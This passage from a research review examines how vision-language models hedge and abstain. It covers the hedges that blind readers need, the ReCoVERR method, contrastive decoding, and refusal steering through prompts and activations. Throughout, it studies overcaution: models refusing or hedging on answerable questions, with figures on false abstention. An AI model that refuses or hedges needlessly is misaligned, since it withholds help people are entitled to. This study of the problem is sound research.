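The result supports hedges that point to a specific doubtful detail. Chen and colleagues contrast these with the general warnings that earlier work attached to captions, such as "there's a small chance I could be wrong". A long description mixes reliable and unreliable claims, and a general warning doesn't help the reader tell them apart.

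But "red, pink, or magenta" in their system records an actual disagreement between descriptions. A model that has learned to hedge during training might use the same words without any such disagreement. Participants also rated the descriptions as less reliable overall when they saw the variations. That is an improvement if they had trusted the descriptions too much, but needless hedges could also lower trust without exposing any errors. The study didn't compare a model's ordinary hedged description with a plain one, so it can't show how blind readers respond to a single model's hedges.

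Readers also differ in what they want. In interviews for *Misfitting With AI* (2024), some blind participants thought it important for descriptions to convey uncertainty, through numbers or wording. They worried that the humanlike tone of newer tools encourages too much trust. Others had no strong opinion and cared mainly about getting a task done. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a 2017 study by MacLeod and colleagues that found a similar split, with some visually impaired people preferring captions that cover more and others preferring captions that are more often right. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research suggesting that blind users sometimes treat AI as more reliable than it is, which is a reason to keep warranted hedges even if some readers find them tiresome.

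### A test for needless hedges

Counting hedges can't distinguish a warranted hedge from an evasive one, because the wording may be identical. A better test would use pairs of photographs of the same scene, with a detail clear in one and obscured in the other. For example, a car might be plainly red in daylight, while an orange street lamp makes its colour uncertain at night. Warranted hedges about the colour should appear mostly in descriptions of the night photograph.

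Take two invented models that each describe 100 such pairs:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges the colour when it is clear | 10 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Hedges the colour when it is obscured | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

Models C and D both hedge 70 times, so the program in *ClaimDiff-RL* would give them the same count, even though only Model C's hedges contain information about the photograph.

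To measure the effect of training, researchers would also need to know what the model could recognise beforehand. They could ask the original model for the car's colour ten times, as Song and colleagues did with factual questions, and keep the clear photographs for which it was right at least nine times. If the trained model hedges about those colours and the original didn't, the new hedges are needless, because the colours are clear in the photographs and the original model could reliably identify them.

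The test should also count omissions, because a model that writes "a car" instead of "a possibly red car" hedges less but gives the reader less information. The test should then compare the accuracy of hedged and unhedged claims, scoring "possibly red" as if it were "red". Readers can use the hedges to decide what to double-check if 60% of a model's hedged claims and 95% of its unhedged ones are right, but not if both figures are 90%.

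People would have to decide which photographs are clear, at least for a sample, because the strict judge's accuracy at this is unknown.

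## Experiments that change refusal without retraining

Researchers can make a vision-language model refuse more or less often without retraining it by adding an instruction, changing how it picks each word, or altering its internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). Because the weights stay fixed, a correct answer that appears after such a change means the model was already able to answer, unless it was a lucky guess. However, most of these experiments push models towards refusal, and several use only unanswerable questions, so they show how easily refusal shifts but rarely whether a refusing model could have answered.

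### Adding an instruction

Before any refusal training, Suresh and colleagues gave their three models the same 900 unanswerable questions with different instructions. The evidence instruction was to refuse if the image didn't contain enough evidence or the answer was uncertain. The general instruction was only to refuse a request that "should not be answered", and the safety instruction concerned harmful requests. Each instruction came either before or after the question. The table gives the change in the refusal rate in percentage points.

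| Instruction and position | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal rate) | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Evidence, before | +27.0 | +38.9 | +30.3 |
| Evidence, after | +19.4 | +30.8 | +45.2 |
| General, before | +41.4 | +30.9 | +21.6 |
| General, after | +33.1 | +18.4 | +27.3 |
| Safety, before | +13.2 | +6.3 | −1.6 |
| Safety, after | +10.3 | +0.2 | −2.3 |

The evidence instruction raised refusal by 19.4 to 45.2 points. Moving it after the question lowered refusal by about 8 points in both InternVL models but raised it by 14.9 points in Qwen. Just moving the instruction can therefore change the refusal rate more than some of the training methods did.

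For InternVL3-2B, the general instruction had a larger effect than the evidence instruction, even though the general one doesn't mention images or evidence. Much of the increase in that model may come from permission to refuse rather than closer inspection of the picture.

Qwen had the largest increase in refusals, which also came in large part from questions where refusing is of doubtful use. Of its 407 additional refusals, 189 were on subjective and philosophical questions, which mostly call for an opinion. Its refusal rate on these questions rose from about 6% to 68%.

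None of these experiments measured how much accuracy drops on answerable questions. The drop can be severe, as Hasanov and colleagues found when a similar instruction made a LLaVA model lose most of its correct answers on UNK-VQA.

### Equal totals, different refusals

With the safety instruction after the question, InternVL3-8B switched between answering and refusing on 114 of the 900 questions. It refused 58 that it had answered without the instruction and answered 56 that it had refused. These changes nearly cancelled out, so total refusals rose only from 239 to 241.

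The published rates for each type of question show where the changes went:

| Type of question | Refused without the instruction | Refused with it |
|---|---|---|
| Needs missing context (222) | 100 | 79 |
| False premise (188) | 118 | 138 |
| Subjective or philosophical (305) | 8 | 10 |
| Vague description (185) | 13 | 14 |
| All (900) | 239 | 241 |

Chance is unlikely to explain opposite shifts of about 20 questions in two categories, although some answers would have changed anyway if the model sampled its words at random. The instruction to answer harmless requests normally may have made the model more likely to guess at missing context. The same instruction included a request for a brief explanation, which may have helped the model detect false premises.

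Training could produce the same pattern on answerable questions, adding over-abstentions without changing the false abstention rate. Only a question-by-question comparison would reveal the new over-abstentions.

None of the questions in Suresh and colleagues' experiment could be answered from the image, so the 56 new answers aren't recovered correct answers. Measuring whether correct answers are recovered requires a test with answerable questions.

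### Checking an answer before withholding it

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a method, ReCoVERR, to recover correct answers that a confidence threshold would withhold. In one of their examples, someone asks how many colours of tile a floor has. BLIP2 answers "two", which is right, but with low confidence. ReCoVERR then works as follows:

1. A language model turns the question and the answer into a statement, in this case that the floor has two colours of tile. An object detector and a captioning model add some general facts about the picture.
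2. GPT-3.5 writes ten related questions, such as which colours the tiles are, and BLIP2 answers them.
3. The system keeps only the confident replies. If the user tolerates an error rate of 10%, BLIP2 must be at least 90% confident. Here it confidently replies "red and white".
4. A language model estimates how likely the original statement is given the reply, and how likely it is given the reply's negation. The system counts the reply as relevant if the two probabilities differ by at least 0.2.
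5. If the relevant facts together give the statement a probability of at least 0.9, the system answers "two". Otherwise it asks more questions, for up to ten rounds, and then abstains.

The follow-up questions can also expose a mistake. BLIP2 answered with 53% confidence that a bus had the colours of the British flag, but it answered a follow-up question with 93% confidence that the bus was yellow and blue. The system correctly withheld the first answer.

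The next table shows the results on A-OKVQA. The BLIP2 and InstructBLIP results come from versions whose confidence scores the researchers had adjusted to match the models' accuracy.

| Model | Tolerated error | Threshold only: answered | Threshold only: error rate | ReCoVERR: answered | ReCoVERR: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 10% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 23.6% | 14.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 26.4% | 8.5% | 38.7% | 11.8% |
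| LLaVA-1.5 | 10% | 25.1% | 8.2% | 45.4% | 11.3% |
| BLIP2 | 20% | 21.9% | 11.9% | 36.7% | 16.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 20% | 56.6% | 17.5% | 65.0% | 18.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20% | 59.3% | 16.5% | 72.7% | 19.5% |

At the same tolerated error rate, the systems answered about 8 to 20 more questions per hundred. But their actual error rate rose each time, and when the tolerance was 10%, every model exceeded it.

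For LLaVA-1.5 at the 10% setting, ReCoVERR adds about 17 correct answers and 3 wrong ones per hundred questions. LLaVA would also have answered more questions with a looser threshold, so part of this gain doesn't require follow-up questions. A straight line between LLaVA's two threshold results gives an error rate of about 14.6% at the coverage ReCoVERR reached, compared with ReCoVERR's 11.3%. Errors usually become more common as confidence falls, so the error rate with a real threshold would probably be lower than this estimate. ReCoVERR's advantage over a looser threshold is probably less than three points.

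The recovered answers also don't always show what the model itself could see. At the 10% setting, the object detector and captions alone raised BLIP2's coverage from 3.4% to 23.4%, and the follow-up questions added only 0.2 points. For LLaVA-1.5, the outside tools raised coverage from 25.1% to 30.0%, and its own replies to the follow-up questions raised it further to 45.4%. LLaVA had evidently perceived many relevant details in pictures where its first answer fell below the threshold.

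Accepting less certain replies recovers more correct answers but lowers accuracy. When Srinivasan and colleagues accepted BLIP2's replies at 50% confidence instead of 80%, the system gave 85.9% of BLIP2's correct answers, up from 51.0%, but the error rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%.

ReCoVERR starts with an answer that the system is about to withhold. If a model writes a refusal instead of an answer, a researcher would have to get it to guess before using ReCoVERR.

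### Contrastive decoding and lost abstentions

Another way to reduce hallucination without training is to change the decoding, the procedure that picks each next word from the model's probabilities. Visual contrastive decoding runs the model on the original image and on a noisy copy. It then favours tokens that become more likely when the image is clear. If $c$ is a token's log-probability with the original image and $r$ its log-probability with the noisy one, the token's score is

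$$(1+\alpha)\,c - \alpha\,r$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast and is usually 1. A token that is equally likely with both images keeps its original score, while one that depends on the clear image gains.

This method makes models less inclined to abstain. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on nine models with photographs of food. Without an instruction to abstain when unsure, the models abstained in 3 of 21,816 responses. A method meant to reduce hallucination therefore doesn't necessarily make models more cautious, but this one also led them to name dishes they couldn't recognise.

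Adding an abstention instruction helps less than one might expect, partly because contrastive decoding first discards every token that is less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. In a sample of 875 comparisons between an abstention and an answer, no abstention passed this filter without the instruction, and only about a third passed with it.

The subtraction then removes part of the instruction's effect. A noisy image is hard to make out, so the instruction usually raises the score of abstaining more there than on the original. Suppose it raises that score, relative to naming a dish, by 2 with the original image and by 3 with the noisy one. With $\alpha = 1$, the net effect is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, half of its effect on the original image alone. Leaving the instruction out of the noisy branch gives 2 × 2 = 4, which overshoots. With that version, one LLaVA model abstained on about three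 quarters of all the food questions.

Zhang and colleagues propose a score that keeps the instruction's effect at exactly its original size:

$$g + \alpha\,(c - r)$$

Here $g$ is the token's log-probability with the original image and the instruction, while $c$ and $r$ come from prompts without the instruction. In the example, the net effect is 2. On the LLaVA model, this score produced as many correct answers as ordinary contrast, which has the instruction in both branches. But ordinary contrast kept only half as many justified abstentions as this score did, and almost all the missing ones became wrong answers.

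The fix hurts performance on answerable questions. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 512 VizWiz questions, about a third of them unanswerable. The false abstention rate can be calculated from their published figures. In this table, "before" means ordinary contrastive decoding without an abstention instruction, and "after" means the new score with the instruction. The answer score is the average credit for matching human answers across all 512 questions.

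| Model | Correct abstention, before and after | False abstention, before and after | Answer score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.7%, 78.9% | 0.6%, 34.7% | 24.6, 14.0 |
| LLaVA-Mistral | 6.0%, 79.5% | 0.6%, 32.7% | 16.4, 14.5 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 4.2%, 68.7% | 0.3%, 18.5% | 25.2, 26.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 7.8%, 50.6% | 0.3%, 10.7% | 22.6, 16.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.1%, 70.5% | 0.3%, 16.8% | 35.4, 27.2 |

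Qwen2.5-VL abstained on 118 more answerable questions and lost the equivalent of about 54 correct answers. Many of the new abstentions must have replaced wrong answers, but a good number were probably over-abstentions. MiniCPM-V2.6's answer score rose slightly even though the model abstained on nearly a fifth of the answerable questions.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the abstentions mainly to the instruction, so the new score preserves both justified and false abstentions. They rank methods by the sum of the answer score and the credit for correct abstentions. On VizWiz, the new score improved this total for all nine models, but the ranking could reverse with fewer unanswerable questions. If all of Qwen2.5-VL's answer credit came from answerable questions, its two versions would tie when about 81% of the questions were answerable.

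### Steering the activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. To find a direction to steer in, Suresh and colleagues recorded the activations of each original model on questions it had refused and on questions it had answered, using the same mix of question types in both groups. They subtracted the average for the answered questions from the average for the refused ones, which gives a direction $v$. At each step of writing a response, they then changed the activations $h$ in one layer of the model to

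$$h + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and dividing by the length of $v$ makes sure that only its direction matters.

Steering increased refusals of unanswerable questions in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by 1.1 to 15.1 points. As controls, the researchers also tried a random direction and one computed after shuffling the labels "refused" and "answered". Neither clearly increased refusal, so the effect doesn't come from merely disturbing the activations. However, they tested only one control direction of each kind per model, and with only two of the seven prompts.

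Each model also received four requests per image to describe or list the contents of 176 images. None refused any of the 704 requests, with or without steering, and accuracy on MMMU changed by less than half a point. These results are evidence against blanket refusal, but the tests didn't include open-ended questions about specific details. The same was true of the tests on the models that Suresh and colleagues trained to refuse.

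Suresh and colleagues only added the direction that increases refusal. Subtracting it would be more informative about over-abstention. If a model that refuses to read a clock gives the right time after the subtraction, it could still read the clock when it refused.

Hasanov and colleagues steered a LLaVA model with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Using custom multiple-choice questions, they looked for features that were more active when the model correctly abstained and features that were more active when it correctly answered. While the model read the prompt, they added the directions of the three best abstention features and subtracted those of the three best answering features. To keep the model answering answerable questions, they steered less strongly when the abstention features weren't already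 active.

| Test | Answerable: correct, before and after | Unanswerable: correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 37.5%, 31.5% | 33.2%, 50.3% |
| MM-UPD, correct option missing | 81.1%, 80.4% | 32.3%, 40.9% |
| MM-UPD, options from another question | 78.8%, 77.9% | 65.3%, 77.4% |
| MM-UPD, wrong image | 76.3%, 75.1% | 78.1%, 84.6% |

Steering lowered accuracy on answerable questions by at most 1.2 points on MM-UPD. On UNK-VQA, accuracy fell by 6 points, or about a sixth of the correct answers, so the protection for answerable questions only partly worked. These figures don't separate new refusals from new mistakes. New refusals may explain some of the UNK-VQA drop, though, because its unanswerable questions are hard to tell from its answerable ones, and Ahmed and colleagues' training experiments produced the most false abstention when the two kinds of input looked alike.

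On UNK-VQA, steering still did slightly better than a simpler method that rejects an answer when the model's word probabilities are spread out. The simpler method had nearly the same accuracy on unanswerable questions (49.8%) but only 29.0% on answerable ones. An instruction to abstain did better than steering on two parts of MM-UPD. On one, where the correct option was missing, the model handled both versions of a question properly 37.7% of the time with the instruction and 30.2% with steering. On the part with mismatched images, steering did better (57.6% versus 52.3%).

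### What the activations contain

A model's activations can hold information that its response doesn't reflect. He and Chen tested models on their VAD-R test set in two ways, by asking each question directly and by asking whether it was answerable. Three closed-source models abstained on only 16.3% of the unanswerable questions when asked directly, but classified 94.9% of them as unanswerable when asked to judge. They also wrongly classified 31.6% of the answerable questions as unanswerable when asked to judge, compared with abstaining on 2.0% when asked directly.

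To test whether information about answerability is present during direct answering, He and Chen examined the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-3B just before it began its response. They computed the difference in average activations between answerable and unanswerable questions in the judging format, then scored the activations from direct questions along that direction. The score correctly ranked a random pair of answerable and unanswerable questions about 90% of the time, only slightly below the 92% for activations from the judging format.

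The model's activations thus separate the two kinds of question fairly well before it answers, even though it seldom abstains. He and Chen suggest that ordinary training rewards answering so consistently that this information has little effect on the response.

Their method for closing the gap, Rep2Act, requires training. The model learns to write A for answerable or U for unanswerable before its reasoning and answer. The training pushes the scores of the two letters apart and makes the rest of the response follow the chosen letter. At test time, the system combines the letter's probability with a prediction made from the activations. On VAD-R, the 3B model correctly chose whether to answer or abstain on 86.3% of questions, up from 56.7%, and the 7B model did so on 88.7%, up from 59.3%.

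The improvement probably came with some false abstention. Half of the 300 test questions are answerable. The 3B model's published precision and recall imply that about half of its 41 errors were abstentions on answerable questions, or about 14% of those questions. The eight open models in He and Chen's comparison had abstained on none of them when asked directly.

The gap in VAD-R is evidence of too little abstention, because the models had information about missing evidence and answered anyway. Evidence of over-abstention would be a model refusing questions that its activations indicate are answerable. This would not prove over-abstention, because a model can represent that a clock is visible without being able to read it.

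In a case closer to the reverse, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) found in *When Safety Overrides Vision* that models that abstain under a safety instruction can still hold the visual evidence needed to answer. The instruction tells a model to abstain when an answer is uncertain or unsupported, so it is more like Suresh and colleagues' evidence instruction than a rule about harmful requests.

This finding doesn't carry over to training against hallucination, because training changes the weights, and a model that refuses afterwards may have lost the ability to answer correctly. A model that answered correctly before being given an instruction still has that ability, since the instruction doesn't change its weights. Gupta and Chakraborty didn't compare models before and after training against hallucination, so their results don't establish whether the ability survives it.

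Researchers could test whether a trained model can still answer the questions it refuses by suppressing its refusals without changing its weights. Ahmed and colleagues came close to this when they reduced false abstention by lowering the score of the token that begins a refusal, but they had trained their models on explicit refusals. For a model trained only to avoid unsupported statements, researchers would need to take answerable questions that the original model reliably got right and the trained one refuses, then suppress the refusal and check the answers.
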